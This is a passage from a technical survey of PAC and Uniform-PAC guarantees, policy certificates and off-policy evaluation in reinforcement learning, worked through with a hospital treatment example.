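Later work sharpens these results. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one reference policy's behaviour and then estimate only how other policies differ from it. This often takes fewer samples than estimating each policy separately. But their algorithm has to enumerate every deterministic policy, and the example with 16 states has more than 10^192 of them. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the enumeration. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible environments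 and draws from it until it finds one in which the current best policy is not optimal. It then explores where that environment and its current estimate would look most different. As δ approaches 0, no algorithm needs fewer episodes to leading order. The proof assumes that there is a single optimal policy and that the algorithm must find exactly that policy (ε = 0).

The savings can be large in practice too. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supplemented a fixed set of records with simulator queries aimed at the comparisons between policies that the records left undecided. This took 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or sent them wherever data were thin.

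An instance-dependent rate can't be used for planning, because nobody knows the gaps in advance. A hospital could run an algorithm with such a rate and hope it stops early, but it would have to plan for the worst-case amount of experience.

### When there are too many states to list

If we replace the example's 16 states with the billion possible states of a 30-measurement chart, SAH³/ε² comes to 34 trillion episodes. A useful guarantee for a large problem therefore needs to replace S with a smaller quantity, and Steier surveys the candidates.

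The simplest is the number of features. In a linear MDP, d known numbers describe each state-action pair, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. Steier credits Jin, Yang and Wang with a rate of d³H⁴/ε². With ten features, this gives 160 million episodes, however many states there are. A tabular MDP is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair, but for the 64 pairs of the small example this more general formula gives 42 billion episodes instead of 512,000.

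A low-rank MDP has the same structure, but the learner has to discover the features. For example, a robot's camera can produce an enormous number of images, yet what happens next may depend only on which of twenty rooms the robot is in. The rank is then at most twenty.

Jiang and colleagues introduced the Bellman rank, which applies to a set of candidate value functions. A candidate's Bellman error is the difference between the value it assigns to a state and action and the reward plus the value it assigns to what comes next. For the optimal value function, this error averages zero everywhere. The candidates' average errors form a table with a row for every policy that could bring the learner to a given step and a column for every candidate. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table. If it is 5, then five well-chosen rows determine all the others, and a candidate with zero average error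 in those five rows has zero average error in every row. The learner can therefore reject bad candidates without visiting most states. The Bellman-Eluder dimension, from Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, extends the idea to more kinds of problem.

### Assumptions that are hard to check

These results need assumptions about the candidates, and the two most common are realizability and Bellman completeness. Realizability means that the set of candidates contains the right answer, for instance the optimal value function. Bellman completeness means that if we take any candidate and compute the reward plus the value it assigns to the best next action, the resulting function is also in the set. Adding candidates makes realizability more likely, but not necessarily completeness, because the set must also contain the function computed from each new candidate.

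Realizability and completeness are both hard to verify for neural networks. A network's last layer is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, but this alone does not justify using the linear rate with d equal to that layer's width. Steier warns that arbitrary deep-network features violate realizability and can produce misleading confidence, and adds that completeness is rarely checkable in practice. Checking realizability directly would require the optimal value function, which is what the learner is trying to find.

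Steier proposes testing the assumption indirectly by collecting data with a random policy, fitting value functions to the data, and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If the errors grow, the features are inadequate. The assumption may still be false if they don't, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter. On the 50-state chain in the last section, the test would almost certainly miss the only reward, which is at the far end.

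### The cost of assuming nothing

One can instead drop these assumptions and ask only for a policy nearly as good as the best in some class Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal one. This is agnostic policy learning. Li presents a "no free lunch" result for it: there are policy classes for which the sample complexity is at least of the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, SA} / ε²,

even with a simulator. Here returns lie between 0 and 1, and S counts a state separately at each step. The small example therefore has 320 states, and SA/ε² is 1,280/0.05², or 512,000 once more.

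Each term in the minimum corresponds to a simple method, and together these methods nearly achieve the bound. A learner can run every policy in Π and keep the one with the best average, which takes |Π|/ε² episodes. It can learn the whole table, which takes SA/ε² episodes. Or it can choose every action at random and judge each policy by the episodes whose actions match the ones that policy would have chosen. This takes about A^H/ε² episodes, because on average only one random episode in A^H matches any particular deterministic policy. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is one in 1.1 trillion.

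With a billion possible charts, 25 doses and ten decisions, A^H and SA are both above ten billion, so only restricting the choice to a small class of policies reduces the experience required. Choosing among 1,000 written treatment protocols at ε = 0.05 would take on the order of 400,000 patients. Choosing among 1,000 image classifiers at the same ε would take about 2,800 labelled images, because each image can be used to test every classifier. A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies, and in the worst case the number of patients needed grows with the number of policies, not its logarithm.

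Li shows that the number of policies isn't always the right measure of a class. Suppose every policy in Π takes the same default action everywhere except in one state, and each has a different exception. There could be a billion such policies, but in any deterministic environment they can reach only about H different state-action pairs at any one step. Li calls the largest such number the spanning capacity and proves that it determines how much experience a learner with a simulator needs in the worst case. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity doesn't guarantee that a small amount of experience is enough. Li constructs a class for which the experience needed grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

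## Why does a PAC guarantee not certify the policy about to be deployed?

Suppose a hospital can gather all this experience and is about to use a treatment policy produced by a PAC algorithm. The current policy has a value of 0.72, meaning that 72% of patients survive. The best possible policy has a value of 0.75, though nobody knows that. With ε set to 0.1, the PAC guarantee would still hold if the new policy's value were as low as 0.65, which would mean 70 more deaths per 1,000 patients than under the current policy.

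One reason a PAC guarantee doesn't certify a particular policy is that the guarantee is relative to an unknown optimum. There are several others. Some of the reasons apply to both mistake bounds and output guarantees, and others mainly to mistake bounds.

### A near-optimal policy can be worse than the current one

Under an output guarantee, the returned policy's value can be as low as V* − ε, so the consequences for the hospital depend on ε.

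| ε | Lowest value allowed | Compared with the current policy | Experience needed, relative to ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 worse | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 worse | 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.72 | equal | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.02 better | 100 |

The hospital needs ε to be at most 0.03, the difference in value between its current policy and the optimal one, but it can't calculate this limit because it doesn't know the optimal value. The better the current policy is, the smaller ε must be. If the current policy had a value of 0.745, ε would have to be at most 0.005, which takes 400 times as much experience as an ε of 0.1. So a PAC guarantee is least useful for replacing a policy that is already good.

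Still, an output guarantee is worth something even when V* is unknown. The optimum is at least as good as any policy one can name, including the current one, so

V^π ≥ V* − ε ≥ (value of the current policy) − ε.

The new policy is therefore at most ε worse than the one it replaces. To bound the new policy's value itself, the hospital needs a lower bound on V*, which it can compute from its own records. If 72% of 10,000 patients survived under the current policy, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the current policy's value is at least 0.708. V* is then also at least 0.708, so with ε = 0.1 the new policy's value is at least 0.608. The PAC guarantee and the Hoeffding bound each fail with probability at most 5%, so this conclusion holds with probability at least 90%.

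That is a valid lower bound, but it is always ε below what the hospital can already certify for its current policy, so the hospital can never use it to show an improvement. To show one, the hospital would need separate evidence that V* exceeds the current policy's value by more than ε.

With a mistake bound, the same inequality holds whenever the algorithm isn't making a mistake. The hospital doesn't know when that is.

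### The next policy may be one of the mistakes

Suppose an algorithm makes mistakes in at most 5,000 episodes, and it has already treated a million patients, one per episode. At most 0.5% of those episodes were mistakes, but the chance that the next one is a mistake could be higher, since the algorithm may have made only ten mistakes so far and may be about to make the other 4,990.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to mistake bounds, including Uniform-PAC ones. It also notes that performance often drops sharply during learning, for instance when the algorithm starts to explore a new part of the state space. A long run of good results therefore doesn't show that exploration is over.

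An output guarantee avoids this problem because it applies to one identified policy. However, Dann and colleagues point out that someone has to choose ε in advance, and that the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that runs before the algorithm stops. If the hospital runs out of money after 90% of the required episodes, it has no guarantee for its current policy, even though that policy may be nearly as good as the final one would have been. To address this, they propose a policy certificate, a bound that the algorithm outputs before each episode.

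### The guarantee ignores how the data turned out

A PAC theorem fixes ε, δ and the amount of experience before learning starts, and later results do not change them. Suppose the hospital adopts the returned policy and only 55% of the first 600 patients survive. Hoeffding's inequality puts the policy's value below 0.60, at 95% confidence. If the guarantee had held, the value would be at least 0.62, since the current policy achieves 0.72. This was therefore probably one of the 5% of runs in which the guarantee fails. The theorem is still true, because it describes the algorithm's success rate over many runs, but it is no longer a good reason to use this policy.

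The fixed amount of experience also has to be enough for the hardest environment in the class. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the success probability of exploration, argue that if R-MAX's visit threshold is as high as the theory requires, it will explore as though it were in the hardest environment and usually perform poorly. At the thresholds used in practice, the theory makes no prediction. Nor does it make one for a hospital that has 20,000 patients when the theorem requires 512,000. By contrast, a confidence bound can be computed from any number of episodes, though with few episodes it may be too low to be useful.

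This criticism applies only partly to instance-dependent algorithms, but the data affect only when such an algorithm stops. The guarantee is still that the returned policy's value is within ε of V*.

The class of environments can also be wrong. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warns that people often force real problems into an MDP by ignoring hidden information, and that an analysis based on the MDP doesn't account for the resulting error. If a chart omits something that affects how patients respond, the hospital isn't in the class that the theorem covers. Hoeffding's bound is unaffected because the average of observed returns doesn't depend on the Markov property.

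### Policies from other sources

Both kinds of PAC guarantee describe what one algorithm does, so they don't cover a protocol that a committee wrote or a policy from a different algorithm. Strictly, they also don't cover the returned policy once a doctor has changed one of its doses.

The proofs of these theorems rely on a more general result, the simulation lemma, which bounds the error of a learned model for every policy. A hospital with an accurate enough model could therefore use the lemma to evaluate the committee's protocol. R-MAX leaves some state-action pairs unknown and treats them optimistically, but the hospital could instead assign them a value of zero. Subtracting the lemma's error bound from the model's estimate would then give a lower bound on the protocol's value. However, an accurate model again requires a lot of data, and the bound would be very low for a protocol that often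 reaches unknown pairs.

### Learning can do harm before the guarantee applies

Choosing among 1,000 treatment protocols at ε = 0.05 takes on the order of 400,000 patients. If the protocols have an average value of 0.65 and the hospital tries them all equally often, about 28,000 more patients die during the search than would have died under the current policy. The PAC guarantee then ensures, at the chosen confidence, only that the selected protocol has a value of at least 0.70, which is below the current policy's 0.72.

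These deaths don't violate an output guarantee, because it covers only the final policy. A mistake bound limits the number of bad episodes but not how bad they are. Learning in a simulator harms nobody, but V^π and V* are then values in the simulator, so the guarantee applies to patients only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

Safety during learning is therefore a separate requirement. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) defines it formally, using a negative reward to mark a dangerous action. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes a dangerous action and it makes at most a polynomial number of mistakes. The definition measures mistakes against the best safe policy, since the best policy overall might be dangerous.

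Making each step safe with high probability would not be enough. An algorithm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a dangerous action at each step has a 63% chance of taking at least one within 10,000 steps, and it will almost surely take one eventually.

No algorithm can meet this requirement by learning alone, because it must take its first action before it has any data. Roderick and colleagues therefore start the learner with a set of actions known to be safe. They also give it a measure of how similar state-action pairs are, so that it can learn about a risky action by trying a safe one that resembles it. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. The algorithm adds a new action to its safe set only after establishing that there is a safe way back. This requires knowing every state the action could lead to, so Roderick and colleagues also assume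 that no possible transition has a probability below a known minimum.

These assumptions are strong, but the experiments show why one might make them. In a gridworld of five islands surrounded by dangerous states, Roderick and colleagues counted how often each algorithm entered a dangerous state.

| Algorithm | Has a mistake bound? | Average dangerous states, islands | Average dangerous states, platform game |
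|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | yes | 5,016 | 542 |
| Occasional random actions | no | 915 | 768 |
| Model-based interval estimation | yes | 85 | 83 |
| Their safe algorithm | yes | 0 | 0 |

Model-based interval estimation is another optimistic algorithm, which explores mainly the states a good policy might visit. On the islands, R-MAX was more than five times as dangerous as random exploration, even though only R-MAX has a mistake bound. In the platform game, the order was reversed. Whether an algorithm has a mistake bound is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is while it learns.

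### 10^17 steps against 10^3

Thomas objects mainly to the amount of data that PAC algorithms need. According to the dissertation, a recent PAC algorithm needs about 10^17 time steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy in a small gridworld, whereas Thomas's methods find an improved policy with high confidence after about 10^3. Those methods use part of the data to propose a policy and the rest to test it.

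The 10^17 comes from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. Thomas doesn't give the settings, but the theorem's constants are all explicit, so we can recompute the number. The gridworld has 16 positions and 4 actions. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^17 steps, or about 5,000 years at a million steps a second. The result depends heavily on the settings. Raising ε to 1, a tenth of the maximum value, lowers it to 8 × 10^14, while raising γ to 0.99 with ε at 0.1 increases it to 9 × 10^20.

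Even this number bounds only the mistakes, not the total steps, and most of it probably reflects a loose proof. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the rate at the same settings is only 6.4 million, so those factors multiply it by about 25 billion. Zurek and Chen's much later guarantee, for a learner with a simulator, comes to about 87 billion samples. A simulator gives a different kind of access to the environment, but the smaller figure suggests how much a careful analysis can lower the bound.

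The 10^3 figure comes from an experiment. Thomas tested policy improvement on an easier version of the gridworld, with episodes of at most 10 steps and a starting policy whose value was 0.22. With 50 episodes (at most 500 steps), only one of the four variants ever changed the policy, and that variant uses an approximate confidence bound that can fail more often than stated. With 700 episodes (at most 7,000 steps), all four improved on the starting policy. So 10^3 is about the right order of magnitude, though the variants with strict guarantees may need several thousand steps.

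The two numbers are therefore amounts of data for different tasks. The larger one is for learning near-optimal behaviour in any MDP of that size that meets the theorem's assumptions, without needing a starting policy. The smaller one is for improving on a poor policy in one easy environment. If the starting policy had been nearly optimal, the test would have needed far more data to detect an improvement.

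A fairer comparison would use the number of steps a PAC algorithm takes in this gridworld. R-MAX with a threshold of 20 makes at most 64 × 20 = 1,280 visits to unknown state-action pairs. Every move is deterministic and no two squares are more than six moves apart, so it would probably finish within 10,000 steps, although it would have no guarantee at that threshold. The gap is mostly due to the difference between what theorists can prove for every environment and what happens in an easy one.

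Thomas's algorithms may return "No Solution Found", however far the current policy is from optimal. As Thomas acknowledges in his dissertation, conservative policy iteration, an earlier algorithm by Kakade and Langford that fixes its data requirement in advance, will with high probability replace the current policy with a better one if the current policy is far enough from optimal. But in the gridworld, it would need more episodes for a single improvement than Thomas's methods need to get close to the optimum. Thomas calls this comparison unfair, because Kakade and Langford's bounds were meant to show how the data requirement scales, and probably nobody intended to run the algorithm with the constants from the proof.

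### PAC bounds as a way to compare algorithms

The same defence applies to PAC theory in general. Strehl and colleagues, for example, put the bounds for several algorithms into one framework partly to understand how R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning differ. The constants hardly matter for this purpose. Random exploration takes exponentially many steps on a long chain, which is a good reason to avoid it there, whatever the constant in R-MAX's bound.

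The theory has also changed how people build algorithms. For example, the algorithm in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* uses Bernstein's inequality both in its proof and in the confidence intervals that guide its exploration.

This is a good answer to the complaint about 10^17, but an algorithm may have a smaller upper bound only because someone found a better proof. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2016 that the gap between upper and lower bounds was too wide to rank algorithms confidently. Theorists have since closed much of that gap for the rates, but not for the constants. Even algorithms with the same guarantee can perform very differently, as they did on the 50-state chain.

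But if PAC theorems are designed to compare algorithms, as this defence holds, they do not certify the policy the hospital is about to deploy. They can help the hospital choose an algorithm and plan how much data to collect, but the hospital still has to evaluate the resulting policy. If it is willing to run that policy, 600 new patients are enough to give a lower bound with a half-width of 0.05, whereas learning the policy may have taken hundreds of thousands.

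## Can a learning algorithm say how good its next policy is?

In 2019, Dann and colleagues proposed policy certificates, which bound the value of an algorithm's next policy before that policy runs, using the data gathered so far. These certificates imply a strong kind of mistake bound called Uniform-PAC.

### One guarantee for every ε

An ordinary mistake bound allows an algorithm such as R-MAX to stay almost ε below optimal forever. To rule this out, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proposed a guarantee that holds for every ε at once.

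A separate bound for each ε would not be enough. Each bound may fail in 5% of runs, and these need not be the same runs, so with 20 values of ε it is possible that every run violates one of the bounds. Uniform-PAC instead requires all the bounds to hold together. Write N_ε for the number of episodes in which the algorithm's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. Then

P(N_ε ≤ F(ε) for every ε > 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

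where F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). In the runs where this holds, the algorithm's policies converge to optimal, since only finitely many can miss by more than any given ε.

To achieve this, an algorithm has to keep learning forever, with confidence intervals that remain valid through infinitely many updates. Some earlier optimistic algorithms used intervals with a width proportional to √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action. If the algorithm stops trying an action, T grows but n doesn't, so the interval widens until the action looks promising again, and the algorithm ends up retrying every bad action infinitely often. UBEV, the algorithm that Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill propose, replaces ln T with ln ln n, so the interval for a neglected action stays the same. The new term also grows slowly,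 reaching only 2.8 after ten million trials.

In their experiments, UBEV learned with the settings its proof requires. Delayed Q-learning, with the waiting times its proof requires, would not have updated its policy once in ten million episodes, even with only five states. They cut those times by a factor of 1,000, so its guarantee no longer applied. For small ε, UBEV's F is about SAH⁴/ε² when transition probabilities can differ from step to step, which is H times the optimal rate.

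### Why this implies a regret bound

Regret is the total shortfall from optimal over the first T episodes:

R(T) = Σ (V* − V^π_k), summed over episodes k = 1 to T,

where π_k is the policy in episode k. If the return is 1 for survival, regret is the expected number of patients who die but would have survived under the best policy.

One can add up the shortfalls episode by episode, or slice them by size. In the second method, each small increase in ε contributes in proportion to the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds ε. That number is at most F(ε), and it can't exceed T either, so

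R(T) ≤ ∫₀¹ min{T, F(ε)} dε.

Suppose F(ε) = 100/ε² and the hospital has treated a million patients, so T = 1,000,000. Below ε = 0.01, F is over a million, so T is the smaller limit and this part of the integral is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The part from 0.01 to 1 is 100 × (100 − 1) = 9,900. The regret is therefore at most 19,900, or about two patients in every hundred. In general, if F(ε) = C/ε², the regret is at most 2√(CT), so the bound on the average loss per patient shrinks as T grows.

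A mistake bound for one ε doesn't have this consequence. If the algorithm stays 0.05 below optimal, its regret grows by 50,000 with every million patients. A regret bound doesn't imply a mistake bound either. An algorithm could run the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy in all the others. Its regret after T episodes would be at most √T, which is excellent, but it would keep making severe mistakes forever.

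The regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, and this is hard to avoid. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill prove that no algorithm can have both a finite mistake bound for small ε and an expected regret that always grows more slowly than T. To have a finite mistake bound, an algorithm must eventually stop trying an action that looks worse. Occasionally that action is actually better, and the algorithm then loses some reward in every later episode.

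### A bad policy can still come late

With F(ε) = 100/ε², up to 400 policies can be more than 0.5 worse than optimal, and they can come after a million good ones. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee that rules out such late failures. It requires the shortfall in episode t to be below a limit that depends on t, for all t at once. The best possible limit shrinks like 1/√t.

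Optimistic algorithms are bad at guaranteeing the quality of their next policy because they return to doubtful actions late in learning. Liu and colleagues prove that one such algorithm, though near-optimal by the Uniform-PAC standard, can have a shortfall of order t^(−1/4) in some late episode t. Ignoring constants, that is 0.03 at t = 1,000,000, compared with 0.001 for a shortfall of order t^(−1/2). Algorithms that permanently discard an option once the data rule it out can achieve the t^(−1/2) rate.

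For MDPs with a finite number of states, their algorithm's limit is about √(S³AH⁵/t). With 16 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, this falls to 1 (5% of the maximum return) after 52 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also has to enumerate every deterministic policy, so nobody could run it on a problem of that size. The limit does apply to the next policy, but it can be calculated before learning begins because it doesn't depend on the data observed.

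### What a certificate has to satisfy

A policy certificate does use the data. Before each episode k, the algorithm outputs its policy π_k, an interval for that policy's value, and an upper bound ε_k on how far that value falls below optimal. Dann and colleagues call their two requirements an individual policy certificate (IPOC) bound.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is correct: in every episode, the value of π_k is inside the interval and its shortfall is at most ε_k.
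2. The certificates become small. Either there is a limit, for every ε, on the number of episodes in which ε_k exceeds ε, or there is a limit on the sum of ε_k over the first T episodes.

An algorithm could satisfy the first condition without learning anything, by always outputting the interval from 0 to 1, with ε_k = 1. The second condition requires the certificates to shrink. The shortfall is never larger than a correct certificate, so the policies must improve too. An algorithm with a limit on the number of large certificates is therefore also Uniform-PAC.

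The hospital can also use the certificates to identify a good policy. If at most F(ε) certificates can exceed ε, at least one of the first F(ε) + 1 must be ε or less, and the hospital can see which. The hospital doesn't have to choose ε beforehand, and if the money runs out early, it can keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far.

This assumes that every episode poses the same problem. The definition also allows the problem to vary with something observable, such as a patient's medical background. Each certificate then applies to the patient about to be treated. This helps with rare complications, because a certificate for a patient who has one must account for failures that an average over all patients can hide.

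### How the algorithm computes a certificate

An optimistic algorithm already computes one of the two bounds needed, an upper bound on the optimal value, to choose its policy. Dann and colleagues add a lower bound, computed from the same estimated model. Their algorithm for finite MDPs, ORLC, does the following before each episode.

1. Estimate the rewards and transitions from all the data so far, with a confidence interval that depends on the number of visits.
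2. Starting from the last step and working backwards, calculate the highest value of each action that is consistent with the intervals. Choose the action for which this is highest. The result is an upper bound U on the value of the optimal policy.
3. Repeat the calculation for the chosen policy with the lowest consistent values. This gives a lower bound L on that policy's value.
4. Output the policy, the interval from L to U, and ε_k = U − L.

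When the confidence intervals are correct, L ≤ V^π ≤ V* ≤ U, so the policy's value V^π is at most U − L below the optimal value V*.

Take a single state and two treatments, A and B, with one decision per patient. For this case and δ = 0.05, the tighter version of ORLC uses a half-width of

√( 0.52 × (1.4 ln ln n + 8.05) / n )

after n patients. Here are invented results at two points in time.

| | Patients | Survived | Lower bound | Upper bound |
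|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 300 patients: A | 200 | 148 (0.74) | 0.576 | 0.904 |
| After 300 patients: B | 100 | 68 (0.68) | 0.450 | 0.910 |
| After 8,700 patients: A | 8,100 | 6,075 (0.75) | 0.723 | 0.777 |
| After 8,700 patients: B | 600 | 408 (0.68) | 0.584 | 0.776 |

After 300 patients, ORLC chooses B because it has the higher upper bound. The certificate gives B an interval from 0.45 to 0.91 and a shortfall of at most 0.46. The hospital can see that giving B is an experiment and give A instead. A's shortfall is at most 0.910 − 0.576, or about 0.33.

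After 8,700 patients, ORLC chooses A with an interval from 0.723 to 0.777 and a shortfall of at most 0.054. If the hospital's current policy has a value of 0.72, as in the last section, the lower bound is enough to show that A is better. But A's upper bound is barely above B's. If both survival rates stay the same, ORLC will switch to B after about 430 more patients on A, and the certificate will jump from about 0.05 to 0.19. With only a mistake bound, the hospital would not know that the switch was coming.

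B's half-width after 100 patients is 0.23, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.12 for a single lower bound at the same confidence. B's interval is wider because the guarantee covers both treatments, in both directions, after any number of patients. The hospital can therefore check the certificate as often as it likes.

With several decisions per patient, uncertainty about later states adds to the uncertainty at the start. The difference between the two bounds at one step is at most twice that step's half-width plus the average difference at the next step. If the plan has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the bounds are 0.5 apart, that state adds 0.05 to the certificate. The lower bound must also account for the algorithm having chosen its policy using the same data.

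### What the theory and the experiments found

ORLC outputs a certificate above ε in at most about

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for transitions that are the same at every step and returns of up to H. Since certificates imply a PAC guarantee, no algorithm can improve on the first term. For small enough ε, then, having to report on its own policies does not worsen an algorithm's rate.

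However, the second term, which also appears in UCBVI's bound, is larger than the first until ε falls to 1/(SH). In the example with 16 states, the two terms become equal at ε = 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 20, when each is 2.6 billion episodes. The optimal rate therefore applies only at an accuracy that few people would need.

Dann and colleagues tested certificates in simulations, where they could calculate the true shortfalls. One simulated problem had 10 states, 40 actions, a horizon of 5, and rewards that depended on a 10-number description of each episode, such as a customer's background. After two million episodes, they made previously rare descriptions common. The true shortfall and the certificate both jumped, and their correlation over four million episodes was 0.94.

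In a second problem, with one decision per episode, the correlation between the certificate and the true shortfall was 0.88 over eight million episodes. When the certificate was above 0.2, the true shortfall was also above 0.2 in about 42% of cases, so an operator who intervened at that threshold would have done so unnecessarily more than half the time. This is expected because a certificate is the worst shortfall consistent with the data. Certificates can correlate highly with the true shortfall without being close to it.

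A third test had 100 actions and no customer descriptions. The certificates rose when the algorithm was about to explore a poor action. A simpler warning system that checked only whether the customer was unfamiliar would have missed all of these drops in performance.

In separate simulations with 20 states and horizons of 10 and 50, ORLC also learned faster than UBEV and another leading optimistic algorithm. The lower bounds help it explore, because the gap between the upper and lower bounds shows how uncertain each future value still is.

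### Certificates for larger problems

ORLC needs a finite list of states. Dann and colleagues' other algorithm, for varying customers, also needs that list and assumes that rewards and transitions depend linearly on the description. It satisfies only the weaker version of the second condition, which limits the sum of the certificates. Dann and colleagues show that it can output large certificates infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

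Researchers have since extended Uniform-PAC to much broader settings than they have certificates. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers linear problems with any number of states, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers a broader class of models. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) adds problems with deterministic transitions in which every policy's value function is linear in known features. These theorems bound the number of bad episodes but don't identify which episodes are bad. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers the latest policy with general function approximation, but its bounds are worst-case rates with unstated logarithmic factors, so an operator can't use them to calculate a numerical guarantee.

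Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) come closest to certifying the performance of neural-network policies in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights. Every 20,000 training steps, it collects new episodes and computes a lower bound on the average value of policies drawn from that distribution. They tested it on four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the bound became informative within 100,000 steps and mostly tightened as the policy improved.

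Unlike a policy certificate, PB-SAC's bound applies to the average value of many slightly different policies, and it doesn't limit how far they fall short of optimal. It also covers only one batch of data, so δ would have to be divided among 50 successive bounds for them all to hold together. The bound depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the environment's state no longer depends on where it started. The mixing time is unknown, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly rewards stop being correlated. The half-width grows with the square root of the mixing time, so a mixing time of 1,000 gives a half-width about 32 times that for a mixing time of 1, other things equal. An estimate that is too low makes the stated confidence too high.

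*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It trains a network, freezes it, and runs it for some evaluation episodes before computing a bound, so it certifies a finished policy only after that policy has run. Steier's 2025 survey still credits certificates for individual episodes to the 2019 work. No method yet seems to give both parts of a certificate for a neural network's next policy before that policy runs.

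### Averages and live exploration

Certificates bound the expected return, not how much outcomes vary. Dann and colleagues suggested certifying measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) does this for finite MDPs. Its objective averages an exponential function of the return, which can be set to penalise low returns more heavily. Before each episode, the algorithm bounds the next policy's shortfall under this objective and uses the bound to decide when to stop. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers bounds on the outcome of a single future episode in a new task, but these require running the policy first and can use only one episode from each task.

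The other limitation is that certificates don't make exploration safe. The hospital can use them to identify a doubtful policy, but someone still has to decide whether to run it. If the hospital always overrides the algorithm and gives A, the number of patients who have received B stays at 600 and B's interval never narrows. The second condition holds only if the hospital lets the algorithm run its experiments, including those with bad certificates.

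## How can logged data bound the value of a policy that has never run?

Policy certificates and direct trials both require someone to run the policy. A hospital that won't take that risk still has records of patients its doctors treated as usual. If the doctors sometimes did what the new policy would do, those records can provide a lower bound on the policy's value before the hospital tries it on any patient.

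The behaviour policy, π_b, produced the records, and the evaluation policy, π_e, is the one the hospital wants to evaluate. Off-policy evaluation estimates π_e's value from π_b's records. High-confidence off-policy evaluation also gives a lower confidence bound on that value.

### Reweighting the records

Suppose doctors made one decision per patient, choosing at random who received a high dose. Of 1,000 patients, 100 received it, and 80 of them survived. The other 900 received a low dose, and 630 of them survived. The new policy would give each dose to half of the patients.

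The new policy gives the high dose five times as often as the doctors did (0.5 against 0.1), so each high-dose patient should count five times. Each low-dose patient should count 0.5/0.9 times, or about 0.56. The weighted number of survivors is 80 × 5 + 630 × 0.56, or about 750, which gives an estimated survival rate of 0.75. This matches the average of the two doses' survival rates, 0.8 and 0.7, as expected when half the patients get each dose.

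The same correction works for a trajectory with many decisions, although it may look impossible to compute. The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is

P(τ | π) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

and so on to step H. Nobody knows the factors that describe how patients respond. But those factors are the same under both policies, because a patient's response to a dose doesn't depend on which policy chose it. When we divide the trajectory's probability under π_e by its probability under π_b, they cancel:

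w(τ) = P(τ | π_e) / P(τ | π_b) = π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_e(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H).

This ratio is the importance weight. To compute it, the hospital needs only the probability that each policy would take the recorded actions.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the Markov property. If a patient's response also depends on yesterday's dose, or on something missing from the chart, the unknown factors are more complicated but still the same under both policies, provided both policies choose their actions using only what the chart contains.

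Multiply each trajectory's return G(τ) by its weight to get the weighted return, X = w(τ)G(τ). Its expected value under the behaviour policy is

E[X] = Σ P(τ | π_b) × [P(τ | π_e) / P(τ | π_b)] × G(τ) = Σ P(τ | π_e) × G(τ) = V^π_e.

The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the evaluation policy's value. Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and Precup, Sutton and Singh applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000. The trajectories can come from several behaviour policies, as long as the evaluator weights each trajectory using the policy that produced it.

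The evaluator must know π_b. A website's software can log the probability with which it chose each advertisement, but hospital records contain only the doses. A hospital would have to estimate how likely its doctors were to give each dose, whereas the guarantees in this section assume that those probabilities are known exactly.

### Actions that the records don't contain

The sum in the proof covers only trajectories that π_b can produce. For it to equal V^π_e, π_b must have some chance of taking every action that π_e might take:

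if π_e(a|s) > 0, then π_b(a|s) > 0.

This is the support condition. Without it, the sum leaves out some trajectories that π_e would produce, and

E[X] = V^π_e − (the part of V^π_e that comes from the missing trajectories).

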